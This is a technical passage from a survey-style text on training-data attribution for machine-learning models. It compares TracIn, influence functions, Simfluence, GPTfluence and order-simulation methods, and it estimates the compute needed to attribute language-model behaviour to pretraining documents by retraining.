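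TracIn-Ideal also has no obvious extension to larger batches, because the loss changes once for the whole batch. Garima and colleagues say that they cannot divide this change among the examples in the batch. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that training on one example at a time would be far too slow, and that giving every example in a batch the same credit would mix helpful examples with harmful ones. If an example appears in many different batches, the simulator can use regression to estimate its share of the change by comparing those batches. The additive simulator therefore generalises TracIn-Ideal to larger batches.

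### Losses that nobody observed

TracIn-Ideal uses losses that somebody measured during training. To avoid choosing the targets in advance, Garima and colleagues also developed a version that estimates the changes afterwards from gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Let $g_t(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ at step $t$. A step of plain gradient descent on $z_i$ subtracts $\eta_t\,g_t(z_i)$ from the weights, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the target's loss changes almost linearly with the weights, so

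$$L_{t}-L_{t+1}\approx \eta_t\; g_t(z_i)\cdot g_t(x)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. For a model with two weights, gradients of (2, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 2 − 1 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on $z_i$ should lower the target's loss by about 0.1.

The approximation was close in a small network for handwritten digits. Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between estimated and actual changes in loss over individual training steps and 100 test images. But the formula assumes plain gradient descent, and fine-tuning of language models usually relies on optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update. Guu and colleagues found that, with such optimisers, the predicted trajectories often had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale.

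Computing these gradients at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version, TracIn-CP, uses only the checkpoints that developers save at intervals:

$$\text{TracIn-CP}(z_i,x)=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{checkpoints}}\eta_t\;g_t(z_i)\cdot g_t(x)$$

At most checkpoints the run's next batch did not contain $z_i$, so Guu and colleagues call the result a hypothetical loss reduction, meaning how much the loss would have fallen if the run had taken a step on $z_i$ at that point. If we fit the additive simulator to hypothetical losses instead of observed ones, each $b_i$ equals minus the TracIn-CP score divided by the number of checkpoints.

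The hypothetical version can evaluate an example that the model never trained on, and it can take a new target at any time if the checkpoints still exist. It also needs less computation when there are many targets. Guu and colleagues assume that computing a gradient takes twice as much work as computing a loss. Under that assumption, with 10,000 training examples and ten checkpoints, the additive simulator and TracIn-CP need about the same computation for ten targets. For 1,000 targets, the simulator needs about 90 times as much because it requires separate loss measurements for each target, while TracIn-CP can reuse the training gradients. This comparison excludes the training runs.

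Garima and colleagues suggest that TracIn-CP is in one sense better than TracIn-Ideal, because it ignores the order of the data in a particular run. K and Søgaard found that it was also more stable. They trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using two different orderings of the same images. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 for TracIn-Ideal and 0.95 for TracIn-CP. Some of the instability may reflect real effects of order, so a higher correlation is not always better.

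### Influence functions as one last step

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a model whose weights already minimise the average loss over its $n$ training examples. They ask how the best weights would move if $z_i$ counted slightly more in that average. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the final weights, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If $z_i$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the target's loss changes by approximately

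$$-\,\varepsilon\; g(x)^{\top}H^{-1}g(z_i)$$

Dividing by the curvature (the $H^{-1}$ in the formula) makes the effect smaller in directions where changing the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Deleting $z_i$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted change in the target's loss is $\frac1n\,g(x)^\top H^{-1}g(z_i)$. The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, but neither is generally true of a neural network.

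To turn this into a simulator, Guu and colleagues imagine one more training step after the end of the run. The step uses only $z_i$ and follows Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. It changes the weights by $-H^{-1}g(z_i)$, and the same linear approximation as before gives

$$b_i=-\,g(z_i)^{\top}H^{-1}g(x)$$

This is again an additive simulator fitted to hypothetical losses, now with a single checkpoint and a different kind of step.

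The equivalence holds for the ranking of examples but not for the size of their effects. Consider a model with one weight that learns the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, using half the squared distance as its loss. The best weight is 3 and the Hessian of the loss is 1. Deleting the 6 moves the average to 2, fairly close to the 2.25 that the influence function predicts. The imaginary training step on the 6 moves the weight from 3 to 6, because the step is $n = 4$ times too large to represent the example's share in the average. So the values of $b_i$ would simulate real training steps poorly unless we rescaled them.

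Adding up the influences of individual examples can also misestimate the effect of a group. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, note that removing a group can change the best weights so much that a linear approximation becomes inaccurate. They add a second-order term, which improved the correlation with the actual effects in linear models. Guu and colleagues describe a related problem with redundant examples. When 100 documents teach the same essential fact, influence functions split the credit among them, so each may rank below a single document that teaches something less important. TracIn-Ideal tends to credit whichever of the 100 documents came first.

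### What the simulator cannot express

Simfluence-Linear carries only the current loss on the target from each step to the next, so it misses anything the model has learned that doesn't yet affect that loss. Guu and colleagues give the example of a document that teaches a model that Paris is in France and a later one that teaches it that France is in Europe. Together they may teach the model that Paris is in Europe, though neither would be enough alone. If the first document leaves the loss unchanged, the simulator must predict the same effect for the second document as if the first had never appeared. Keeping a longer history of losses would not help, because the first document didn't change any of them.

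For the same reason, the simulator accounts for redundancy only through the level of the loss. Suppose a question requires a name and a date, and each accounts for 2 of an initial loss of 4. A document containing the name lowers the loss from 2 to 0 if the model has learned only the date, but leaves it at 2 if the model has learned only the name. The loss before the step is 2 in both cases, so the simulator predicts the same result.

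Simfluence also doesn't account for the learning rate or the information about earlier gradients stored in the optimiser. Developers usually vary the learning rate during a run, and a batch moves the weights further when the rate is high. But each example has the same $a_i$ and $b_i$ throughout, so the fitted values can only average the example's effects over these conditions.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, give a formula that does include the learning rate. They estimate how much the final loss on the target would rise if we removed $z_i$ from step $s$ and left the rest of the run as it was:

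$$\eta_s\; g_T(x)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\,g_s(z_i)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_k$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $k$. The product in brackets describes how later training weakens or alters the effect of the removed example. For instance, if many later documents also cover quantum computing, an early document on the subject has less influence on the final model. Simfluence-Linear has a simpler counterpart. With one example per batch, removing step $s$ changes the final loss by

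$$(L_{s-1}-L_s)\times a(c_{s+1})\times\dots\times a(c_T)$$

so a single factor for each later step takes the place of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network.

The simplification rules out some patterns that may occur in practice. Wang and colleagues applied their method to a language model with 410 million parameters and estimated the average influence of each batch on the final loss. It was high for a brief period at the start, low for most of the run, and then gradually rose again. Simfluence-Linear cannot produce such a curve, on average, when the data arrive in random order. Removing any one step leaves a random sequence that is one step shorter, and because the formula treats all steps alike, the expected final loss is the same whichever step we remove. (The curve itself comes from the approximation above, not from retraining.)

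Simfluence-Linear needs only a record of the training data and of some quantity that changes during training, not the model's weights or gradients. Guu and colleagues therefore suggest using it to predict other measures, such as accuracy, and applying it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. But in reinforcement learning, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* describes, removing one episode changes what the model does next, and so what data it later learns from. A simulator that takes the whole curriculum as given cannot predict that change.

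Finally, the simulator has no values for examples absent from the recorded runs. Guu and colleagues propose using a neural network to compute these values from an example's content. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024) later did this in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*.

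## How accurate are simulated training runs?

Guu and colleagues tested Simfluence by simulating fine-tuning runs and then carrying them out. They used two language models of about 3 billion parameters each, T0 and T5-LMA XL, and three datasets of short questions. The task in RTE is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in COPA to choose which sentence plausibly comes next, and in Winogrande to identify what a pronoun refers to.

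For COPA and RTE, each run made four passes through 64 examples drawn at random from a pool of 100. For Winogrande, each run made one and a half passes through 1,024 examples from a pool of 1,536. All runs used batches of four. The researchers did 32 runs for each combination of dataset, model and tuning method. They fitted the simulators to 20 runs, used 2 to choose the strength of the penalty, and kept 10 for testing.

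Simfluence scores its simulators in two ways. The mean squared error compares simulated and actual losses at every step, averaged over targets. The rank correlation compares how the targets rank by simulated and actual loss at the end of the run.

### Comparison with TracIn

TracIn-CP has to store a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, which takes too much space for a full model of this size. Guu and colleagues therefore included it only when they tuned T0 with IA3, a method that changes a small number of parameters and leaves the rest alone. The results were:

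| Simulator | COPA: squared error | COPA: rank correlation | RTE: squared error | RTE: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn-CP, 10 checkpoints | 5.873 | 0.448 | 3.317 | 0.040 |
| TracIn-CP, all steps | 5.792 | 0.469 | 3.733 | 0.034 |
| Simfluence, additive only | 2.506 | 0.786 | 3.096 | 0.543 |
| Simfluence, multiplicative only | 1.557 | 0.763 | 5.818 | 0.599 |
| Simfluence-Linear | 1.503 | 0.886 | 0.819 | 0.887 |

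Simfluence-Linear's squared error was about 75% lower than TracIn-CP's on both datasets, even though TracIn-CP had an unfair advantage. TracIn-CP's predictions were on the wrong scale, so the researchers multiplied each predicted trajectory by the factor that best fitted the true losses of the test run.

The table also suggests that the source of the improvement differs between tasks. The additive simulator differs from TracIn-CP with all steps only in using observed losses instead of hypothetical ones. On COPA, switching to observed losses accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction in error, and adding the multiplicative term accounts for the rest. On RTE, the proportions are roughly reversed.

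### Results across models and tasks

The other experiments tuned all the parameters. Simfluence-Linear's accuracy varied widely (the ± figures are standard deviations, apparently over the ten test runs):

| Model and tuning | Task | Squared error | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, multiplicative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, IA3 | COPA | 1.503 ± 0.494 | 0.886 | 0.763 |
| T0, IA3 | RTE | 0.819 ± 1.222 | 0.887 | 0.599 |
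| T0, full | COPA | 0.272 ± 0.425 | 0.628 | 0.629 |
| T0, full | RTE | 6.709 ± 14.756 | 0.813 | 0.609 |
| T5-LMA, full | COPA | 0.175 ± 0.113 | 0.565 | 0.672 |
| T5-LMA, full | RTE | 2.290 ± 2.575 | 0.399 | 0.086 |
| T5-LMA, full | Winogrande | 0.910 ± 0.104 | 0.383 | 0.339 |

The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.57 for T5-LMA, well below the 0.89 for T0 with IA3. Guu and colleagues have no explanation for these differences.

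On COPA with T5-LMA, the multiplicative-only simulator ranked the targets better than the full simulator. The full simulator can represent everything the smaller one can, so it should fit the recorded runs at least as well, apart from the effect of the penalty. Its worse ranking on new runs is therefore a typical sign of overfitting. However, the full simulator had a lower squared error (0.175 against 0.240), so which simulator is better depends on the measure.

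On RTE, the standard deviation of the squared error was larger than the mean in every setting. Squared errors cannot be negative, so a few runs must have had very large errors. For full tuning of T0, one run with an error of about 50 and nine with errors of about 2 would produce roughly the reported figures. One possible cause is that factors above 1 amplified early errors. A developer who simulates a single run on RTE can't rely on the average error.

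The squared errors are also hard to compare between rows, because they depend on how much the losses vary. T5-LMA on COPA had the smallest error in the table but only a moderate rank correlation. If many targets end with similar losses, even small errors can put them in the wrong order.

### How much data did the simulators need?

For COPA and RTE, the figure of 20$n$ to 60$n$ training steps made sense only as a count of appearances of examples. The same is true for Winogrande, as arithmetic from the stated settings shows:

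| | COPA and RTE | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the pool ($n$) | 100 | 1,536 |
| Appearances of examples in 20 runs | 64 × 4 × 20 = 5,120 (about 51$n$) | 1,024 × 1.5 × 20 = 30,720 (20$n$) |
| Training steps, at four examples per batch | 1,280 (about 13$n$) | 7,680 (5$n$) |
| Steps for each unknown value | 6.4 | 2.5 |

Someone who planned for 20$n$ actual steps would therefore collect four times as much data as the Winogrande simulators had.

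It is less clear that this amount was enough. Winogrande had the fewest data points per unknown value and the lowest rank correlation, which more runs might have improved. But T5-LMA did almost as badly on RTE with two and a half times as much data per unknown, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Every simulator was fitted to 20 runs, and varying that number would have shown how many are enough.

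### Has the simulator learned what each example does?

The rank correlation has the same weakness as the pooled correlation for datamodels. It compares different targets within one run, and some targets are harder than others whatever the model trains on. Each target has its own simulator, fitted to that target's losses in 20 earlier runs, so the simulators could produce a high correlation by learning which targets usually end with a high loss, without learning anything about individual training examples.

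A simple baseline would give all the training examples the same $a$ and $b$, leaving two unknowns per target instead of $2n$. The loss in accuracy would show how much accuracy depends on fitting separate values for each example. Guu and colleagues compared Simfluence-Linear only with TracIn and with its additive and multiplicative versions, all of which give each example its own value.

The plots in Simfluence are better evidence, because in several of them the simulated loss rises and falls at the same steps as the real loss. Each run used a different random order of examples, so a simulator that ignored the contents of the batches could not have predicted when these sudden changes would occur. However, the plots cover only a few targets and don't show how much of the overall accuracy comes from predicting these changes.

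The test runs were also random samples from the same pool as the runs used for fitting. That is a fair test of the simulator, but not of the uses Simfluence proposes for it, such as removing a whole group of documents. Ilyas and colleagues tested their datamodels on deliberately chosen removals. A similar test for Simfluence would compare the simulated difference between two curricula with the actual difference.

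### Simulating examples that no run has included

GPTfluence, the simulator that Chai and colleagues built, calculates $a_i$ and $b_i$ from the text of the training example and the target instead of learning them separately for each pair. A pretrained encoder, which stays fixed, turns each text into a list of numbers $e(z)$. The simulator then learns four matrices that convert these lists into influences:

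$$a_i = \big(W e(z_i)\big)\cdot\big(U e(x)\big),\qquad b_i = \big(W' e(z_i)\big)\cdot\big(U' e(x)\big)$$

For instance, if the first pair of matrices turns the training example into (1, 0.5) and the target into (0.2, 0.4), then $a_i$ = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The rest of the calculation is the same as in Simfluence. All examples share the same matrices, so the matrices don't grow with the dataset, and anyone can run the calculation on a new text.

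Chai and colleagues collected more than 350 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, at six sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The runs covered five tasks: judging whether one text implies another (RTE), judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), turning structured data into sentences (WebNLG), and translating between German and English.

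In one set of experiments, the 410-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on each task separately, using 128 of 200 examples in each run. The average squared error was 0.015 for GPTfluence and 0.026 for Simfluence, but their rank correlations were nearly identical, at 0.933 and 0.931. On RTE, GPTfluence's error was no lower than Simfluence's (0.036 against 0.035).

GPTfluence did much better when the models trained on a mixture of tasks with written instructions:

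| Model size | Squared error: GPTfluence | Squared error: Simfluence | Rank correlation: GPTfluence | Rank correlation: Simfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.860 | 0.779 |
| 1 billion | 0.055 | 0.537 | 0.900 | 0.737 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.066 | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.880 |

Chai and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the more varied data, which makes it inefficient to learn separate values for every example.

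These averages include some very easy cases. For translation with the largest model, GPTfluence had a squared error of 0.001 and a rank correlation of 0.999. TracIn-CP and a cruder method that uses gradients from only the final model both had 0.001 and 0.997. This suggests the losses hardly changed during training, in which case predicting no change might have been just as accurate.

The results also weaken the case for Simfluence over TracIn. With the 410-million-parameter model, TracIn-CP's average squared error was 0.413, lower than Simfluence's 0.770. Simfluence had the higher rank correlation with that model, and it had the lower error with the two larger models.

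### New training examples and new targets

The encoder's main purpose is to handle unseen text, and here the results depend on which text is new. The rank correlations for separate fine-tuning were:

| What the simulator had not seen | RTE | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.746 | 0.985 |
| The training examples | 0.913 | 0.892 |
| The targets | −0.024 | 0.123 |
| Both | −0.048 | 0.190 |

Chai and colleagues describe the generalisation as robust, and note that it is better for new training examples than for new targets. But the ranking is close to random for new targets, and even with new training examples the squared error rose about tenfold on RTE (from 0.036 to 0.346) and more than a hundredfold on WebNLG (from 0.011 to 1.251).

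The simulator keeps a high rank correlation when it has seen the targets but not the training examples, and loses it when it has seen the training examples but not the targets. We would expect this if the correlation mostly reflects how hard each target is.

When the models trained on the mixture of tasks, generalisation was worse. The rank correlation for new training examples was −0.082 on RTE and 0.358 on WebNLG. For new WebNLG targets it was 0.247, with a squared error of 22.6. TracIn-CP treats every target as new, since it never learns from a target's recorded losses, and it had a correlation of 0.836 and a squared error of 0.05 on WebNLG with the 410-million-parameter model. (The targets in the two tests may not have been the same.)

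Letting a simulator's predictions depend on up to ten previous losses instead of one raised the rank correlation on RTE from 0.746 to 0.785, but did not help on WebNLG. Recording the loss only every tenth step cut the time needed to collect the data by almost 90%, and GPTfluence's error was still comparable to Simfluence's.

Chai and colleagues also used GPTfluence to look for mislabelled data, a task closer to attribution. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of film reviews, then ranked the reviews by each one's simulated effect on itself. Checking the reviews in this order found about as many wrong labels as checking them in random order, and slightly fewer than using TracIn-CP. This shows that a simulator can predict losses well and still be a poor guide to which examples are faulty. However, correcting the labels in GPTfluence's order produced a more accurate classifier than either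 alternative, especially when only a small share of the data had been checked.

### Predicting a new order from one run

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, simulate runs with gradients instead of records of many runs. They carry out one reference run and save the weights $\theta_t$ after each step. At every saved point they then calculate the update $u_t(B)$ that each batch $B$ would have caused, and how that update would change if the weights were slightly different, $u_t'(B)$. If $\gamma_t$ stands for the estimated weights under a new order, and $B$ is the next batch in that order, the next estimate is

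$$\gamma_{t+1}=\gamma_t-\eta\,\big[u_t(B)+u_t'(B)\,(\gamma_t-\theta_t)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The second term in brackets corrects for the distance between the two runs. A more elaborate version adds a second-order correction.

Yang and colleagues' method outputs a full set of weights, so researchers can evaluate any target afterwards, whereas Simfluence predicts the loss on one target chosen in advance. The formula also accounts for Adam, the optimiser that put TracIn-CP's predictions on the wrong scale. But preparing the method for $T$ batches means calculating $T^2$ updates, which takes about as many gradient computations as $T$ complete runs, so it saves computation only when researchers compare many batch orders. Yang and colleagues report that it was up to 132.6 times faster than retraining.

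They tested it on a 636-million-parameter language model trained for one pass over Wikipedia articles, which were split into 8 to 256 batches. For each number of batches, they retrained the model with ten random batch orders and compared the predicted and actual perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Their baseline was a random guess between the best and worst actual results. With 8, 32 and 256 batches, the simpler version's average error was 20%, 22% and 56% lower than the baseline's, and the second-order version's was 59%, 48% and 22% lower.

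A random guess is a weak baseline. If the actual results are spread evenly over a range $R$, a random guess is wrong by $R/3$ on average, while always guessing the middle is wrong by $R/4$, which is 25% less. Some of the reported improvements over random guessing are therefore no larger than the improvement from a constant guess, which contains no information about order.

The method was more convincing as a way to search for a good batch order. With 256 batches, the best order it found gave an actual perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.370 for a random order. With 16 batches, the figures were 1.452 and 1.460, and sorting the batches by difficulty did about as well (1.453). Retraining also confirmed one of the method's predictions about individual batches, that the model memorizes text better when the text appears late in training.

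### Forecasting a run without looking at its examples

Other recent methods predict the result of a run from more general information. *TuneAhead* (2026) learns from past fine-tuning experiments to predict a model's final score, using properties of the dataset and the training settings, so that developers can cancel unpromising runs. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) predicts pretraining losses and test accuracy from model size, the number of training steps and the shares of five data sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub.

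In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make such forecasts. They collected 682 real training runs and showed 11 language models the first 20% of each curve, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of its code. The models then predicted eight later points on the curve. The skill score compares the models' error with the error from assuming that the curve stays at its last observed value. A score of 0 means no improvement over that assumption, and 1 means a perfect forecast.

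On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65. LC-PFN, a network that extrapolates the curve without information about the experiment, scored 0.62. The language models had a clearer advantage on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. On 211 runs that individuals and groups had uploaded to Hugging Face, often with sparse records, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31 and LC-PFN scored 0.07. No method gave reliable early warning of failing runs. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught only 41% of the failures.

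Showing the models past runs helped more than letting them run code and search the literature. Adding the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves by 39%. Running code and searching the literature improved the skill score by at most 0.11 and cost up to 18 times as much as a single answer.

This kind of forecast does not attribute the curve to training examples, because its inputs do not identify the examples in the run. Suppose we remove one document that would have appeared halfway through training. The settings and the first 20% of the curve stay the same, so the forecast does not change and the document's implied influence is zero. Removing an earlier document might alter the observed part of the curve, but we would have to retrain to find out how. LC-PFN's score also shows that a forecaster can predict a smooth loss curve well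 without any information about its causes.

Language models can sometimes predict the effect of a training change from a description of it. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Given the description, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

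In principle, a prompt could describe a missing document in the same way. But a single document would usually have a far smaller effect than the code change, whose effect was about 19 times the standard deviation between seeds (0.006) in one of the study's controlled sweeps. Checking a forecast of such a small effect would require the many repeated runs that attribution by retraining already needs.

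## Why can't a large model's pretraining be repeated thousands of times?

Ilyas and colleagues could afford 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks because each took only 17 seconds to train on half the data, using one A100, a graphics processor (GPU) made for data centres. That comes to 5.1 million seconds, or about 1,400 GPU-hours. The figure agrees with the speed they report, 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight A100s. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, which this section uses throughout, the training cost less than $3,000. (Rental prices vary, and every dollar figure below rises or falls in proportion.)

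The whole study also included networks trained on a tenth, a fifth and three quarters of CIFAR-10, and others trained on FMoW, for a total of nearly four million networks. If training time is proportional to the size of the subset, the CIFAR-10 networks took about 8,500 GPU-hours, which a university laboratory could still manage.

Each training run of a large language model needs far more compute, and there are far more training examples to score. Each example also probably has a smaller effect relative to the noise from random seeds. Using a small language model removes the first obstacle but not the other two.

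### The compute for one run

Researchers usually estimate the compute for training a language model as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $C$ is in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six.

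A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens is small by the standards of 2026, but one training run needs $7.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP. An H100, the successor to the A100, performs about $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second if it runs at 40% of its peak speed, or $1.44\times10^{18}$ per hour. The run therefore takes about 500,000 GPU-hours and costs $1 million. This estimate is optimistic, since real training runs also lose time to failures and communication between GPUs.

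A run on half the data needs half the compute, so 300,000 such runs need about $1.1\times10^{29}$ FLOP. That is more than 200 times the roughly $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP that outside estimates give for Grok 4, a large model xAI released in 2025. The runs would cost $150 billion and take 86 years on a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

Training on smaller subsets doesn't obviously help. Each run takes less compute, but Ilyas and colleagues trained more networks to compensate. They trained 300,000 networks on 50% subsets of CIFAR-10 and 1.5 million on 10% subsets, so the total amount of training was the same for both sizes.

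### How the number of runs grows with the data

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ images, so the 300,000 networks amount to $6n$. For FMoW, where $n = 21{,}404$, the researchers trained 150,000 networks, or about $7n$, each on half of the images. The researchers chose these ratios, and two datasets are too few to establish a rule. With the LASSO penalty, even 10,000 CIFAR-10 networks, or $0.2n$, gave useful datamodels.

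If the number of runs did have to grow in proportion to $n$, tracing behaviour to pretraining data by retraining would be infeasible. The Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps with 1,024 text sequences per batch (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). That is about 146 million sequences, so $6n$ would be almost 900 million runs.

Whether $m$ must grow with $n$ depends on how widely influence is spread over the training data. Suppose that $k$ documents affect the target, each by about $\delta$, and that their effects add up. A random half of the data includes each document with probability 1/2, which gives the output a variance of $k\delta^2/4$. Let $r$ be this variance as a share of the total, $\sigma^2$, with seed noise making up the rest. Then $\delta^2 = 4r\sigma^2/k$, and substituting this into the earlier formula for the difference of means, $m = 16\sigma^2/\delta^2$,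 gives

$$m = \frac{4k}{r}$$

If the choice of data explains a tenth of the variance and 200 documents matter, 8,000 runs are enough to put each of those documents' estimated effects two standard errors from zero, however large the corpus is. If that tenth of the variance is spread evenly over 20 million documents, it takes 800 million runs. Even without seed noise ($r=1$), estimating the effects by the difference of means would take four runs for every document that matters.

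Finding 200 documents among 20 million is harder than checking 200 already picked out. Among $n$ estimates that contain only noise, the largest is typically about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard errors from zero, which is 4.7 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 5.8 for 20 million documents. Requiring 5.8 standard errors instead of two raises the number of runs from 8,000 to about 67,000. But a 400-fold increase in candidates, from 50,000 to 20 million, raises the number of runs by only 55%.

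When influence is sparse, the number of networks needed can therefore grow very little with $n$, and the LASSO is designed to take advantage of this. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that influence there is fairly concentrated, since datamodels worked with far fewer networks than they would need if influence were spread evenly over the 50,000 images. The data-support experiments also suggest this, because removing a few hundred images was often enough to change a prediction.

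The LASSO cannot recover influence that is spread across many examples in tiny shares. If 10,000 web pages state the same fact, each page's weight is tiny, as with the duplicates described earlier. The LASSO would set most or all of these weights to zero, even though a model trained without any of the pages might not know the fact. The penalty also doesn't reduce the seed noise in each run.

Fitting the datamodels would become a problem too. For CIFAR-10, the inclusion vectors for 300,000 networks took up about 60 gigabytes. Standard LASSO programs ran out of memory or took too long, so Ilyas and colleagues wrote their own. With 20 million documents and $6n$ runs, the vectors would take up almost 10 petabytes in the same format, or 300 terabytes if each entry were stored as a single bit.

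### Measuring seed noise in pretraining

The formula also requires a value for $\sigma$, the seed noise, which few researchers have measured in pretraining because doing so requires repeated runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of language-model evaluation, describes training large models with different seeds as too expensive and instead uses the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run. This is a doubtful substitute for attribution, since those checkpoints share their starting weights and nearly all of their training history. They can be similar to each other and still differ from what another seed would have produced.

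Existing measurements come from small models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on 200 million tokens, changing the starting weights and the order of the data. The standard deviation of the loss between runs was 0.0082. It was 0.0076 in five more runs with only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 with only the data order changed.

If the two sources of noise were independent and added up, together they would give 0.0105. The actual figure is lower, so either source alone seems to be enough to cause most of the variation. Fixing the starting weights would then save few runs, unlike in the tiny networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, where the starting weights caused most of the noise. But a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the differences between the three figures are not reliable.

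Other studies also found little variation in the average loss. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained 111-million-parameter models with five seeds for each setting. The runs ended with very similar losses, except when the learning rate was held at its maximum, where the training loss sometimes spiked. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five seeds. The seed caused more uncertainty in the measured loss than the limited size of the validation set did.

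*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) went further by changing the training text itself. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three separate billion-token collections from the same source, for 12 to 20 passes. The standard deviation of the validation loss across the three collections ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0032, depending on the batch size and other settings.

So replacing the whole training set with another sample of the same kind barely changed the average loss. A billion tokens is about a million documents, if a document has 1,000 tokens on average. If the documents' effects are independent and add up, a standard deviation of 0.0032 between collections means that individual effects typically differ by $0.0032/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.000003, at most. The true value must be lower, because some of the variation is seed noise. Measuring such effects with random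 halves of one collection would take at least $4n$ runs, or four million.

This is a harsh test, because very few documents should have much effect on the average loss over a whole validation set. Attribution usually concerns a single target, and a closely related document may affect that target much more. But seed noise is also larger for a single target, because averaging over many texts cancels much of the noise.

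Van der Wal and colleagues compared Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different seeds for each size. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds, but the models often got different questions right. Agreement between their individual answers, measured by Cohen's $\kappa$, settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%.

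The number of runs needed therefore depends mainly on the ratio of the document's effect to the noise for that particular target:

| Effect of the document | Runs to put it two standard errors from zero | Runs to make it stand out among 20 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 64 | about 540 |
| $0.1\sigma$ | 1,600 | about 13,000 |
| $0.01\sigma$ | 160,000 | about 1.3 million |
| $0.001\sigma$ | 16 million | about 130 million |

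The first row shows why Zhang and colleagues could measure memorization with only 400 models. Most attribution questions are about a document's effect on other text, and they found that effect to be far weaker.

Unstable runs can add much more noise. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Suppose a fifth of all runs end with a loss 0.1 higher than the others, and the standard deviation among normal runs is 0.008. The overall standard deviation is then 0.041, so estimating the difference of means equally precisely takes about 26 times as many runs. Discarding the failed runs afterwards would remove this noise but still waste their compute. When Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict a model's final performance from a partial run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to do so reliably.

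None of the smaller models had such outliers. Ten seeds per size are too few to conclude that larger models are less stable, but the outliers are a reason not to assume that noise measured in a small model also applies to a large one.

### The bill for a one-billion-parameter model

300,000 runs are affordable if the language model is small enough. Suppose a model has 1 billion parameters and a corpus of 20 billion tokens, or about 20 million documents. A run on the whole corpus takes $1.2\times10^{20}$ FLOP, which is 83 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. A run on half of it takes 42 GPU-hours and costs $83.

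| | $m$ = 300,000 | $m = 6n$ = 120 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 12.5 million | 5 billion |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $25 million | $10 billion |
| Time on 100,000 GPUs | 5 days | 5.7 years |
| Smallest effect that stands out among 20 million documents | $0.02\sigma$ | $0.001\sigma$ |

A large AI company could pay for the first column, which uses less than 4% of the compute estimated for Grok 4. So the compute for each run no longer rules out the method for a model this small.

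For $25 million, the company would get 300,000 runs, or one for every 67 documents. The same ratio for CIFAR-10 would mean fitting datamodels to only 750 networks. The runs would probably reveal documents with a strong effect on a particular target, such as near-copies of it, but would miss any effect much below 2% of the noise. A cheaper search for similar text could find many of the near-copies.

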